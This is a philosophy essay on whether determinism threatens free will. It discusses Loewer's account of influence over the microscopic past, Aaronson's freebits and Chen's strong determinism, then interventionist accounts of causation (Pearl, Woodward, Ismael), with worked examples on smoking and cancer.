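Suppose Fred would like a certain air molecule at the Battle of Hastings to have been a little further to the left. Each of his possible decisions is compatible with an enormous number of exact pasts, and the molecule is further left in about half of them whichever decision he makes, so he cannot make it more probable that the molecule was there. All that depends on his decision is whether the exact past was one that leads to his eating toast or one that leads to his skipping it, and he cannot use that to get anything else he wants. Nobody could detect the difference, since the records would almost certainly be the same.

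Chen mentions critics, including Adam Elga and Mathias Frisch, who argue that the Mentaculus implies we have more influence than this, sometimes over such things as whether Atlantis existed. If a city sank long ago and left no large-scale trace, keeping today's large-scale state fixed does not settle whether it existed, so its existence might depend on what someone decides now. Even so, nobody could exploit this, because nobody could know which decision went with which past.

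A more ordinary case seems worse for Loewer. Suppose Fred tends to skip breakfast after a bad dream, has forgotten last night's dreams, and shows no other sign of having had a bad one. The probability that he had a bad dream is then higher given that he skips breakfast than given that he eats it. By Loewer's rule, if he had skipped breakfast, he would have been more likely to have had a bad dream. Yet his decision is only evidence of what he dreamt and doesn't affect it. Loewer could answer that dreams leave other traces in the brain, and that once we hold these fixed, the decision is no longer evidence about the dream. This may be true of most real cases, but it makes the difference between evidence and influence depend on how many traces happen to survive.

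Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out that if someone had chosen differently, it seems that no law would have been violated and that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. If the laws are deterministic, standard theories have to reject at least one of these claims. Lewis rejects the first and Loewer the second. Gallow proposes a theory that accepts both. It has to depart from ordinary reasoning somewhere, because if Fred actually has toast and the laws are deterministic, he has toast in every possible world with our laws and our initial conditions.

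### Starting values that depend on later motion

Esfeld (2019), in *Why determinism in physics has no implications for free will*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. As a Humean, he thinks that laws depend on what happens, but he finds it implausible that the laws would have been different if someone had chosen differently. He suggests that part of what physicists call the initial state would have been different instead.

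According to Esfeld's view, which he calls Super-Humeanism, the physical world contains only point particles, the distances between them and the changes in those distances. Mass, charge and the wave function of quantum mechanics are quantities we use to describe the particles' motion simply, not further features of the world. He compares them to the "dormitive virtue" that the doctor in Molière's play uses to explain why opium puts people to sleep. If mass is just whatever makes bodies attract one another in a certain way, saying that they have mass does not explain the attraction.

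The initial values of these quantities therefore depend on more than the initial state of the particles. The right wave function for the first moment is the one that, together with the equations, best summarizes how all the particles move over all of time, including those in Fred's hand as he reaches for the toast. Similarly, the sentence "On Monday Fred bought the loaf that he finished on Friday" describes Monday but is true partly because of what he did on Friday.

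Esfeld thinks that if Fred had skipped breakfast, the equations would have been the same but the initial wave function would have been slightly different. He concludes that the phrase "what went on before we were born" is ambiguous. It may mean only how the particles were arranged, or it may also include values that depend partly on what we do later.

This is a problem for P, van Inwagen's description of the world a century before Fred's birth, which is not supposed to imply anything about other times on its own. If P describes only the arrangement of the particles, it meets this requirement, but P and the laws no longer entail that Fred has toast, because the equations also need the other values. If P includes those values, the entailment holds, but P is then partly about later times, and an incompatibilist can't assume without argument that Fred has no choice about it.

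The argument depends on Super-Humeanism, however. Loew and Hüttemann set aside a later version because it presupposes a non-standard understanding of Humeanism. A more conventional Humean counts properties such as mass and charge as part of the mosaic, and so regards a particle's mass in 1900 as an ordinary fact about 1900. It is also unclear whether different initial values could change Fred's breakfast without changing anything earlier. If the particles had had different masses, the planets would have moved differently long before he was born. The wave function leaves far more room for adjustment, and Esfeld uses it as his main illustration.

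### Pasts that nobody could have measured

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson places his proposal in the same family, which he says Fischer calls "multiple-pasts compatibilism". *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013) distinguishes *macrofacts*, which someone could in principle have learned without disturbing anything, from *microfacts*, which nobody could have learned that way. Whether a dinosaur kicked a certain stone is a macrofact, even if no trace of the kick survives. The quantum state of a photon that struck the dinosaur's tail is a microfact. Aaronson thinks macrofacts about the past are beyond our control but some microfacts may not be. This excludes any influence over Atlantis, since someone could have seen the city.

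Unlike Loewer, Aaronson bases his reply on limits to prediction. Loewer's third law gives a probability for every possible initial state, and so in principle for each of Fred's decisions. Aaronson would regard such a Fred as a mechanism, just as a radioactive atom is a mechanism even though nobody can predict when it will decay. He asks whether some decisions are so unpredictable that nobody could even work out reliable probabilities for them.

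Aaronson thinks human choices might be unpredictable in principle if pieces of quantum information, which he calls "freebits", have survived undisturbed since the Big Bang. No physical process can copy an unknown quantum state, so a predictor could not read a freebit without disturbing it. If a freebit reached someone's brain and affected whether a neuron fired, nobody could have foreseen the resulting decision. Aaronson takes up Carl Hoefer's suggestion that we may then regard the decision as explaining the freebit's earlier state, and not the other way round.

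To avoid contradictions, he adds two rules. A later event can cause microfacts in its past but not macrofacts, and a microfact with a cause in its future cannot cause anything else. Fred's decision could therefore determine the earlier state of a photon, but it could not change what his grandmother did by way of that photon.

Whether freebits exist is a question for scientists. A photon from a laser in the next room does not qualify, because someone could have measured the laser and calculated the probabilities. Photons left over from the early universe are better candidates, but they date from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and they would not reach a person deep in a mine, who is presumably still free. Aaronson concedes that they can't be the only source of freebits. His proposal also depends on how quickly a microscopic change in the brain can alter a decision, and on whether the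 change has side effects that a predictor could measure instead. He remains sceptical of the proposal himself.

The obvious objection is that an unpredictable decision may still follow from the past and the laws. Aaronson thinks we cannot answer metaphysical questions about what determines what, and he claims only that unpredictability is necessary for free will, not sufficient. But prediction does matter to his version of the reply. If someone could always forecast Fred's decisions from macrofacts alone, then even if the microfacts could vary, those decisions would depend on a part of the past that Aaronson himself puts beyond our control.

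### Laws that allow only one history

Loewer's reply requires that the laws allow more than one exact past. Ordinary determinism permits this, because many histories can fit the same laws as long as no two are ever in the same state. Chen defines *strong determinism* as the thesis that the laws allow exactly one history.

One of his examples is a world whose matter forms the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern with a simple rule. Each point of this world corresponds to a number c. Starting from zero, we repeatedly square the number we have and add c. If c is −1, we get 0, −1, 0, −1 and so on, while if c is 1, we get 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and ever larger numbers. There is matter at a point only if its numbers do not grow without limit. If this rule is the law, no other arrangement of matter is possible.

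We could turn any deterministic theory into a strongly deterministic one by adding a law that specifies the exact initial state. But for N particles this law would need 6N numbers, making it far too complicated to belong to the best system. Strong determinism is a serious possibility only if a simple law can pick out a single initial state. Chen argues that a simple law can do this in a version of many-worlds quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe.

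His objection to Loewer has four steps:

1. Suppose that Fred has influence over the past. If he had toast, the exact past would be *s*₁, and if he skipped it, the exact past would be *s*₂.
2. Under strong determinism, each set of laws allows only one past. So *s*₁ requires one set of laws and *s*₂ requires another.
3. So the laws would be different if Fred skipped breakfast.
4. So Fred has influence over the laws, which Loewer denies.

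Loewer could reply that the actual laws are those of the Mentaculus, which allow many pasts. Chen answers that Loewer would have to justify this, and that his compatibilism would still work only for ordinary determinism. That may be enough, since a compatibilist does not have to find free will in every deterministic world. But it would be strange if Fred's ability to skip breakfast depended on whether a simple law picks out the initial state, especially as Chen thinks we might never find out by experiment whether one does.

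If strong determinism is true, the laws allow only one history, so there are no lawful alternatives to consider when we ask what would have happened. Chen points out that by Loewer's analysis we would then have no influence over the *future* either, so Fred could not even affect whether there are crumbs on his plate. Any theory that explains influence by comparing lawful possibilities has this problem. Chen suggests comparing parts of the universe instead, or different branches if the many-worlds theory is true. A Humean could also say that in a strongly deterministic world the laws are partly up to us.

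### Whether a small difference is easier to make

An incompatibilist can object that a different microscopic past is no more up to Fred than a different law of nature. The principle that the past is fixed applies to the position of a molecule at the Battle of Hastings as much as to the battle itself. Fred could skip breakfast only if the exact past had been one that leads to his skipping it. It was not, and he cannot change that now.

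Loewer's defenders can question what supports the principle when it is applied to molecules. We believe that the past is fixed because nobody can unspill milk or bring back the dead, and Loewer agrees about all such cases. Nobody has tried and failed to affect the microscopic past in the way he describes, because nobody could tell whether they had succeeded. And he claims only that the past would have been different all along if Fred had acted differently, not that Fred can *change* it from one state to another.

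But this defence also shows how little "influence" means here. As with the silent telephone, even if the past would have been different had Fred acted differently, this does not show that he was able to act differently. The incompatibilist thinks that the actual past was an obstacle to his skipping breakfast. Loewer has to deny this, but the Mentaculus gives him no reason to, because it only assigns a probability to each decision. Pointing out that Fred's neurons are part of him does not show that the exact state of the world a century before he was born was no obstacle.

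## Causes as what interventions reveal, and why deciding agents need them

The past seems a more serious obstacle to Fred's skipping breakfast if we think it *makes* him eat toast. Russell (1912) argued in *On the Notion of Cause* that physics does not support this idea, because advanced sciences do not refer to causes at all. Other philosophers replied that people need the notion of cause to decide what to do. If both claims are right, the causes that seem to threaten our freedom may belong to the point of view of someone who acts, not to the laws that would make the world deterministic.

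### Physics without causes

Russell starts with the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. If he puts a penny into a ticket machine, an earthquake may upset the machine before the ticket comes out. As with Ted's trip to the fridge, the list of things that might interfere has no obvious end. If the cause included the absence of all of them, it would soon include the machine's whole surroundings, which will almost certainly never be the same again.

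Russell thought that successful sciences replace such sequences with equations. We can use Newton's law of gravitation to calculate the positions of the planets at any time from their positions and velocities at one instant, and no step of the calculation picks out one event as the cause and another as the effect. The calculation also works in both directions, so an astronomer can use today's positions and velocities to work out an eclipse in Caesar's time as well as one in the next century. The future determines the past exactly as the past determines the future, in the only precise sense of "determine" that Russell could find.

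People who fear determinism worry that the past forces them to act, but usually not that the future does. Russell thought they believe this about the past because they compare causes to acts of will. Like Schlick and Ayer after him, he held that compulsion involves a thwarted desire, and he concluded that the problem of free will is "mainly illusory". But Schlick and Ayer accepted that there are causes and denied that they compel us, whereas Russell thought that physics contains no causes that could compel us.

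He still allowed people to say that a stone broke a window. Many sequences are dependable enough for daily life, and he was willing to call the earlier event a cause in that weak sense, even if this meant saying that night causes day. PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism* reports that he later grew more accepting of causal terms in science, and describes a present-day "neo-Russellian" view that causation exists at higher levels but not in fundamental physics.

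### Good and bad strategies

Russell's weak sense of "cause" is not much help to anyone making a decision. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, quotes a letter she received from TIAA, a company that sells life insurance to college teachers. The company wrote that its customers live longer, on average, than those of ordinary insurers, but that it would not be true to say she would live longer if she bought a policy. College teachers presumably live longer whether or not they buy one.

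Laws of association, which describe how often two things go together, do not distinguish buying life insurance from giving up smoking, since both go with a longer life. Yet only giving up smoking is an effective way to live longer, and Cartwright thinks this is true whatever anyone believes or wants. In another of her examples, people trying to stop malaria discovered that spraying oil on swamps worked and that burying contaminated blankets did not. She agrees with Russell that we cannot derive causes from laws of association, but concludes that we cannot do without causes.

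More detailed statistics are not enough to identify effective strategies, as Cartwright's example of the graduate school at Berkeley shows. The school rejected a larger share of its women applicants than of its men, and critics accused it of discrimination. But in most of its 85 departments, women did about as well as men or better; they had tended to apply to the departments with the highest rejection rates. This looks like a good defence. If sorting the applicants by roller-skating ability had removed the difference instead, nobody would accept that as a defence, because we believe that applying to a popular department causes rejection and that skating does not.

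Cartwright therefore proposes that C causes E if and only if C makes E more probable in every situation where all the other causes of E are held fixed. The word "causes" appears on both sides, so this does not reduce causes to probabilities, and she does not think anything could. She allows that two worlds might have all the same laws of association but different causal laws, and expects followers of Hume to dislike this.

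### Seeing and doing

Interventionism starts from the connection between causes and strategies. It holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. X and Y are variables, meaning features that can take different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that how much someone waters a plant influences how tall it grows.

Ismael illustrates the idea with smoking, which causes both bad breath and lung cancer. As with the Manchester hooters and the London workers, the two effects tend to occur together, although neither causes the other. Suppose half of a town's 1,000 people smoke. Bad breath affects 80 percent of the smokers and 20 percent of the others, and cancer affects 20 percent of the smokers and 2 percent of the others. Among smokers, cancer is equally common with and without bad breath, and the same is true among non-smokers.

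| Group | People | Smokers | Cases of cancer | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad breath | 500 | 400 | 82 | 16.4% |
| Fresh breath | 500 | 100 | 28 | 5.6% |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 500 | 110 | 11% |

The group with bad breath contains 400 smokers, 80 of whom have cancer, and 100 non-smokers, 2 of whom have cancer. The group with fresh breath contains 100 smokers, 20 of whom have cancer, and 400 non-smokers, 8 of whom have cancer. An insurance company that knew only whether each person had bad breath could sensibly charge those who did more.

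Suppose someone gives the whole town a mouthwash that always cures bad breath. There are still 500 smokers, of whom 100 get cancer, and 500 non-smokers, of whom 10 do, so the cancer rate is 11 percent, not 5.6. If everyone had to eat raw garlic and so had bad breath, the rate would again be 11 percent, not 16.4. But if an intervention had kept everyone from ever smoking, the rate would have been 2 percent. So smoking causes cancer and bad breath does not.

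The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents such cases with *structural equations*, one for each variable. Let S be whether a person smokes, B whether he has bad breath and C whether he gets cancer. Each U stands for everything else that affects the variable on the left:

1. *S = U₁*
2. *B = f(S, U₂)*
3. *C = g(S, U₃)*

U₂, for instance, might be a random number between 0 and 1, such that a smoker has bad breath if his number is below 0.8 and a non-smoker if it is below 0.2. For cancer, the limits on U₃ would be 0.2 for smokers and 0.02 for non-smokers. Each equation represents a mechanism that we could disrupt without disrupting the others. To represent the mouthwash, we replace the second equation with "B = no" and leave the first and third unchanged. Since B does not appear in the third equation, C stays the same.

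Pearl writes *do(B = no)* for this operation. If P(C | ...) is the probability of cancer given whatever follows the bar, then:

*P(C | B = no) = 5.6%*

*P(C | do(B = no)) = 11%*

The first figure is for people we observe to have fresh breath, which is evidence that they do not smoke. The second is for people whose breath we have freshened, so their fresh breath is not evidence that they do not smoke.

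The philosopher James Woodward asks what an event must be like to count as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists his conditions for an intervention on X with respect to Y, which the mouthwash could fail to meet in four ways:

1. The intervention must be the only thing that now settles X. A mouthwash too weak for heavy smokers would fail.
2. It must not affect Y except through X. A mouthwash that itself caused cancer would fail.
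3. It must not have a cause that affects Y by another route. If worry about health led people both to use the mouthwash and to eat better, and their diet affected cancer, it would fail.
4. It must leave all other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the route through X. If half the smokers happened to give up on the day they received the mouthwash, it would fail.

A well-run experiment that assigns the mouthwash by coin toss is an attempt to meet these conditions. None of them mentions human beings, so a natural event can be an intervention too. The account can therefore apply to the moon's effect on the tides, even though nobody can move the moon.

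### Whether this refutes the regularity theory

Regularity theorists require more for causation than two things often going together. If that were enough, bad breath would cause cancer, and the figures for the mouthwash would refute the theory. The simplest version of the theory does not count smoking as a cause of cancer, since most smokers in the town never get it. A more careful version can use the U terms. When U₃ is between 0.02 and 0.2, cancer always follows if the person smokes and never follows if they don't. Bad breath makes no difference once we take smoking and U₃ into account.

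We can also reach the figure of 11 percent without an experiment, by using Cartwright's method of comparing people who are alike in the other causes of cancer and then averaging over the groups. Whether or not people have bad breath, the cancer rate is 20 percent among smokers and 2 percent among non-smokers. The two groups are equally large, so the average is 11 percent in either case. But this works only if we know that smoking is the right thing to hold fixed.

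Imagine a second town, in which bad breath comes first and some people start smoking to cover it up. Half of its 1,000 people have bad breath, and 80 percent of them smoke, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Smokers and non-smokers get cancer at the same rates as in the first town. This town's table would be identical to the one above. But if everyone had used the mouthwash from an early age, only 200 people would have smoked. There would have been 40 cases of cancer among them and 16 among the 800 non-smokers, an overall rate of 5.6 percent. So the statistics for breath, smoking and cancer are not enough to determine what an intervention would do.

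A Humean can reply that the Humean mosaic contains more than these statistics. In the second town, bad breath came before smoking. Even if nobody had recorded the dates, other facts could reveal the difference. Suppose some people eat a lot of garlic for reasons unrelated to smoking. In the first town, they have bad breath more often than other people, but they do not smoke more or get more cancer. In the second town, they also smoke more and get more cancer. Eating garlic works like an unplanned intervention on breath.

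In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) develops this idea into a theory of what causes are. He now rejects some earlier theories, including one of his own, that identified causes with patterns of correlation, because a cause may not be correlated with its effect. In an example from Germund Hesslow, birth control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause clots too. If the two influences cancelled out exactly, women who took the pill would get clots no more often than other women, although the pill would still affect them in both ways.

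Papineau therefore looks for causes in the laws behind the correlations, and he writes these laws as equations like Pearl's. The equations can be rearranged, so they do not by themselves show which variable depends on which. He finds the direction by requiring the U terms to be statistically independent. In the first town, garlic is part of U₂ and has nothing to do with U₁. If we instead make smoking depend on breath, we need a new term for whatever else affects whether people with a given sort of breath smoke. This term will be correlated with garlic, because people whose bad breath comes from garlic are less likely to smoke than others with bad breath. The terms are then not independent, so the order is wrong. On Papineau's theory, X causes Y if Y depends on X, directly or through other variables, in a system of deterministic laws with independent U terms.

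Papineau suggests that we might see this as a return to a regularity theory, though he leaves open whether the laws are Humean summaries or necessities. It also fits what Russell said about physics. Papineau thinks causation depends on large-scale patterns, so we miss it if we describe the world only in fundamental physical terms.

Papineau still has to show that a system of this sort underlies every case of causation and that no such system runs in the wrong direction. He only outlines his answers to these challenges. If he can meet them, the results of interventions depend on laws that a Humean can accept and on independence among background factors. The figures for the two towns then refute the claim that a correlation is enough for causation, but not the claim that causes are part of the pattern of events.

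### Whether interventions need a free agent

Woodward does not try to reduce causes to anything else. His conditions use the idea of a cause throughout, so critics have objected that his account is circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the circle need not be vicious. To test whether bad breath causes cancer, we have to know whether the mouthwash changes people's breath and whether it affects cancer in some other way, but not whether breath causes cancer. If we had to know that beforehand, nobody could learn anything from an experiment.

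The account also conflicts with other theories, so it is not trivial. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, then on this account his failure is a cause of its death, because an intervention that made him water it would have saved the plant. On theories that require a cause to pass energy or momentum to its effect, the failure is not a cause.

In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to define causes without using causal terms. On their *agency theory*, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They argued that this avoids circularity because we have all known since childhood what it is like to do one thing and so achieve another, and we can learn what "bringing about" means from this experience without already having the idea of a cause.

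The theory has trouble with causes that nobody can control, such as the friction between continental plates that caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989. Menzies and Price answered that seismologists can produce similar effects in artificial models. But a model may look much like the real plates and work differently, since some processes matter only on a large scale. The model has to resemble the plates in its causes, so the theory relies on the concept of causation that Menzies and Price wanted to define.

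Appealing to free action also fails to separate real causes from false ones. Suppose an experimenter sets the needle of a barometer by hand, but always checks the air pressure first and chooses a matching position. Storms will still follow low readings, although the needle does not cause them. This holds whether a free act is one that nobody forces, as many compatibilists think, or one without a deterministic cause, as libertarians think. We get the right answer only if we add one of Woodward's causal conditions, that nothing which affects the weather also affects the experimenter's choice. The theory's failure may help the debate about free will, because if we had to understand free action before causes, we could hardly use causes to explain what makes an action free.

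Another limit is that interventions must come from outside the system being modeled. Ismael quotes Pearl's remark that if we include the entire universe in the model, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Whoever gives the town its mouthwash is outside the three equations, but nothing is outside the universe, and a complete description includes the people who intervene as part of the pattern. For Ismael, this explains why Russell found no causes in the laws of physics, which strictly apply only to the world as a whole. Pearl also calls causal relations fundamental building blocks of physical reality, which is hard to reconcile with his remark.

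A defender of causes could answer that we can still imagine replacing one equation in a model of the universe, even though nothing could carry out the change. If the universe is deterministic, this means imagining an event that the past and the laws rule out, like one of Lewis's small miracles. We could then say what causes what in such a universe, but only by considering worlds that depart from its laws.

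### Why a choice looks like a free variable

Ismael accepts that a complete description of the world contains no causes, and asks why we still need them. Her answer starts from the position of someone making a decision.

Suppose Fred is deciding whether to have toast, and his sister Ann wonders whether he will. Ann can look for evidence, such as the loaf he bought yesterday, and her answer may be wrong. But if Fred decides on toast, "I hereby decide to have toast" is true because he decides it, just as saying "I promise to come" makes it true that the speaker has promised. The same is true if he decides to skip breakfast. Either answer would be correct if Fred gave it, so wanting to be correct gives him no reason to prefer one. He has to ask "Should I have toast?" rather than "Will I?", and to answer that he needs to know what would follow from each decision.

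Fred therefore imagines making different decisions and does not treat his decision as already settled by its causes. An interventionist treats a variable in the same way. Fred's decision has this status only for him, and only while he is deciding. Ann can predict it, and Fred can remember yesterday's decision or forecast next week's.

Elizabeth Anscombe noticed a similar difference between "I am going to be sick", which is usually a prediction, and "I am going to take a walk", which usually expresses an intention. We support the first with evidence and the second with reasons for acting. She found the topic mystifying, but Ismael thinks the explanation is that decisions are self-fulfilling.

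However, only the decision makes itself true, and what follows depends on the world. Ismael points out that a decision to raise one's arm very reliably succeeds, a decision to make a delicious mushroom risotto succeeds less reliably, and one person's decision to save the developing world hardly ever does. The man in Locke's locked room can decide to leave, but he will not get out.

Ismael also uses the experience of acting to explain why causes seem to compel their effects. She imagines resting her hand on the controls of a video game while watching her child play another one, and noticing that some of the movements on the screen follow those of her hand. After trying the knobs and pedals, she feels that she is in the game and making things happen there. The feeling comes from repeatedly acting and watching the result. In the same way, we come to feel that our arm *has to* go up when we will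 it. We then imagine a similar push between billiard balls, and finally one that began with the universe and is still pushing us. But the feeling connects our ideas of actions with our ideas of their results, so it gives us no reason to believe in a push between the events themselves.

This explanation does not show that there is no such push. We learn about weight by lifting things, but stones were heavy before anyone lifted one. Ismael's case also depends on her other claim, that the laws of physics include nothing like compulsion. Someone who thinks that laws govern events may accept her account of how the feeling arises and still say that we have learned about something real.

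Papineau raises the separate problem that actions are not generally interventions. When parents choose between an expensive school and a cheap one, for example, their wealth affects their choice, but it also affects their child's examination results in other ways, so the choice fails Woodward's third condition. If such choices were interventions, we could find out how much expensive schools help simply by comparing their pupils' results with other children's.

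This does not refute Ismael, because she is describing how a choice looks to the person making it. The parents already know how rich they are, so they learn nothing new about their wealth by choosing the expensive school. But they may not know about other causes, such as an ambition that draws them to the school and that they have already passed on to their child. They can still ask what the school itself would do for the child, but they will get the answer wrong if they rely on the results of other families like theirs.

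Whether people think about their choices as Ismael describes is a question for psychologists. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, suggested that people deliberate by using simplified causal models and imagining interventions. When an intervention produces an event, the event is not evidence of its usual causes. On this view, a man who decides to use mouthwash should not take his fresh breath as a sign that he is unlikely to get cancer.

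Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, report four experiments that support this account. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal relations in a scenario rather than on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss exceptions, such as self-deception, in which people draw faulty causal conclusions. A smoker who felt safer from cancer after using mouthwash would be making this kind of mistake. The experiments are evidence about how people reason when they choose, but they do not show that choices lack causes, and Ismael does not claim that they do.

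### One decision, many causes

Someone who thinks that freedom means being the source of one's actions may object that how a choice looks to the chooser hardly matters if its true source lies in the past. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Ultimate Source*, replies that no decision has one true source. He imagines someone who hesitates in front of a burning orphanage and then runs in to save a child. Perhaps she would have stayed outside if her parents had not taught her to help people, but it does not follow that they made the decision instead of her.

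Yudkowsky bases his reply on causal graphs, in which arrows lead from causes to their effects. An arrow might lead from the woman's upbringing to her present state of mind, and another from there to her decision. Her upbringing and her state of mind are then both causes of what she does. There is no limit to the number of such causes, since every asteroid large enough to reach the ground could have prevented President Kennedy's assassination by hitting Lee Harvey Oswald first.

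According to Yudkowsky, the graph also shows that the woman's past affects her decision only through her present state. If her parents had brought her up differently but she had arrived at the fire with exactly the same brain, she would still have run in. Her present state therefore "screens off" her upbringing, much as knowing whether someone smokes makes their breath irrelevant to predicting cancer.

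He suspects that people look for a further source because no single motive seems to settle what they do. The woman's concern for children did not force her into the building, since she would have stayed out if she had needed to prevent a nuclear war next door. She may conclude that something besides her motives made the final choice. But her motives together can settle the choice even if none could alone, just as her neurons together can control a decision that no single neuron controls.

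This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we must be the *only* source of what we do, but many libertarians require less. Kane, for instance, could accept that the woman's upbringing influenced her, provided that it and everything else outside her control did not together settle her decision. In a deterministic world these factors do settle it, however many arrows lie between them and the decision. Screening off is also not enough to make a decision her own, because her present state would screen off the past even if a neuroscientist had secretly designed her character.

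### Whether it is only a point of view

Interventionism gives a compatibilist a clear way to say that decisions matter in a deterministic world. If we changed Fred's decision and left everything before it unchanged, he would eat a different breakfast. His decision is therefore a cause of what he eats, even though it has causes of its own.

The account also gives him less reason to think that the remote past causes him to make toast. Some past events are certainly causes of his breakfast. For example, his grandmother may have given him the toaster, and he would eat something else if someone had stopped her. But if a cause must be something that an intervention from outside could change, then the complete state of the world a century before his birth is not a cause of his toast, because nothing outside the world could have changed it. That state and the laws together still entail that he makes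 toast, and the consequence argument requires only this entailment from determinism.

Russell's point that the laws work in both directions does not remove this problem. The world's complete state tomorrow may entail its state today, just as its state yesterday does, but nobody thinks tomorrow is fixed the way yesterday is.

A critic may also say that Ismael has explained only why Fred *feels* free. Fred's decision is a free variable from his own point of view, but to Ann it is something to predict, and in a complete description of the world it is one more event. Ismael can answer that causal compulsion depends on a point of view too. If both free variables and compulsion belong to the point of view of someone who acts, we cannot keep compulsion and discard free variables when we imagine the universe from outside. This is a strong answer to people who fear that causes compel them, but it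 does not answer Campbell's question, which is not about compulsion.

Yudkowsky thinks a person feels free when she believes that she could carry out each of several actions without interference, does not yet know which she will choose, and is still judging their consequences. He concludes that this feeling is usually accurate, because these things are usually true. But he admits that he is redefining "free will", and says that he generally avoids the phrase because people mean many different things by it.

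Even as an account of when people are free, the deciding agent's point of view is incomplete. The man who cannot bring himself to take a red sweet may still wonder whether to take one, and while he wonders he cannot look up the answer. His decision is as much a free variable for him as Fred's is for Fred. They differ in how their choices respond to reasons, and an observer may be able to judge that more reliably than the man who is deciding.

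## Whether the agent's choice is what brings about the action

Locke's man stays willingly in a locked room, so he may be the source of his staying even though he cannot leave. Philosophers who explain free will as being the source of one's actions can therefore set aside whether Fred could have skipped breakfast. They ask whether Fred is the source of his having toast, and what that could mean if everything he wants and decides is itself caused.

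### Cause or symptom

When Jane walks to a café to meet a friend, we usually explain this by saying that she wants to see her friend and believes that going there will let her. *No Easy Compatibilism* (Cyr and Gilley 2025) describes the causal account of action, on which this desire and belief cause her to walk. A regularity theorist agrees, and takes this to mean that wanting, believing and deciding are events that certain types of movement regularly follow in suitable circumstances. For example, Fred's hunger, his belief that there is bread in the cupboard and his decision bring about his breakfast only in this sense.

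The trouble is that a decision and a movement could both follow from an earlier state of the brain. Let B be a certain state of Fred's brain a second before he decides, D his decision to have toast, and M the movement of his hand towards the bread. Each is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Two sets of equations fit the same record:

- *Chain: D = B and M = D.* The brain state leads to the decision, and the decision leads to the movement.
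- *Fork: D = B and M = B.* The brain state leads separately to both.

In either case, the movement always follows the decision. But in the fork the decision has no effect on the movement, just as the Manchester hooters have no effect on the Londoners, who leave just after they sound. Under the simple regularity theory, the decision is still a cause. Pruning the regularities does not help, because B and D always occur together and we cannot tell which to remove.

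Suppose that B has occurred, and that an intervention prevents the decision by replacing "D = B" with "D = 0" while leaving the other equations unchanged. In the chain, M is 0, and Fred's hand stays where it is. In the fork, M is still 1, so his hand goes to the bread although he has not decided to have any. The decision is therefore a cause of the movement only in the chain.

A shout from the next room just as Fred is making up his mind is a rough, everyday version of this experiment. The shout might also startle his arm, so a single interruption proves little, but a regularity theorist can consider many of them together as part of the pattern. He can also use Hans Reichenbach's principle, discussed by Papineau, that if two things still vary together when certain factors are held fixed, some causal route that avoids those factors must connect them. So if Fred's decisions and movements still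 vary together on mornings when the earlier state of his brain was the same, that state cannot be all that connects them. But if that state always settles his decision, he will decide the same way on all those mornings, and the regularity theorist has to rely on general knowledge of nerves and muscles.

Most people assume that the chain is closer to the truth, and many incompatibilists agree. In *Can Physics Make Us Free?*, Pernu (2017) distinguishes whether the will is effective from whether it is free. He criticises a later book by Ismael, which identifies free will with the pivotal role of decisions in producing behaviour. Incompatibilists accept that decisions are effective and doubt only that people are free to make them.

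### Causes that do not guarantee their effects

One response is that both the regularity theorist and the necessitarian have misunderstood causes. In *Causality and determination*, her 1971 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, Anscombe argued that causing something is different from necessitating it. *What does causality have to do with necessity?* (Steward, 2022) reviews her arguments. If I catch a contagious disease after being near only one person who has it, I know that the contact caused my illness without needing to know that it made the illness inevitable. A doctor probably could not have predicted whether I would fall ill.

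The obvious reply is that the contact was only part of the cause. The whole cause also included how long we talked, my age and my not being vaccinated, and all of this together guaranteed the illness. Anscombe answers that we have no reason to assume such a guarantee always exists. If one person falls ill and another in apparently the same situation does not, it is sensible to look for a further difference, but there may not be one. However, Steward points out that Anscombe also admits chemists worked with valency before anyone could explain it. We might likewise recognise causes without knowing that they necessitate their effects. The example therefore shows that we can identify causes without finding any necessity, but it doesn't show that there is no necessity.

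Anscombe holds that an effect *derives from* its cause, and she thinks that analyses in terms of necessity or universal patterns leave this out. For example, if I catch an illness from someone, my illness came from that person, whatever happens to other people who meet the sick. Steward considers the objection that "derives from" means little more than "is caused by", and suggests that Anscombe may have regarded causation as too basic to analyse. A follower of Hume will ask where we observe this derivation. Anscombe answers that we see things push, cut and carry one another, and that nobody could learn the general word "cause" without already knowing many such verbs.

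If Anscombe is right, Ayer's dilemma about choices fails. He held that a choice is either an accident or the effect of causes that fall under exceptionless laws. On Anscombe's view, Fred's decision can come from his hunger even though it might not have followed. A physicist may object that enough free choices would upset the statistical laws for particles in the brain. Anscombe replies that the same kind of choice need not always go with the same kind of tiny events. Her analogy is a box of moving coloured particles in which the word "Coca-Cola" keeps appearing, although the small patches of colour still obey their usual statistics. She was not a compatibilist, because she thought that free action requires determinism to be false, but she did not think that an action's having causes threatens its freedom.

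Dupré (1995), in *The Solution to the Problem of the Freedom of the Will*, goes further and denies that most of what happens falls under complete causal laws. The opposite view, which he calls *causal completeness*, is that for every situation a law fixes either what will happen next or the exact probability of each possible outcome. Quantum mechanics, as physicists usually understand it, is indeterministic but causally complete.

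Dupré thinks that if laws about particles fully accounted for how particles behave, there would be nothing left for us to bring about. Suppose he reaches for a glass of water. An electron in his finger moves because he wants a drink, but if laws about particles already account for the movement of every particle in his arm, his wanting the drink seems to add nothing. Dupré avoids this conclusion by denying that the laws are complete. He thinks an electron's behaviour often depends on the larger thing it belongs to, such as a person.

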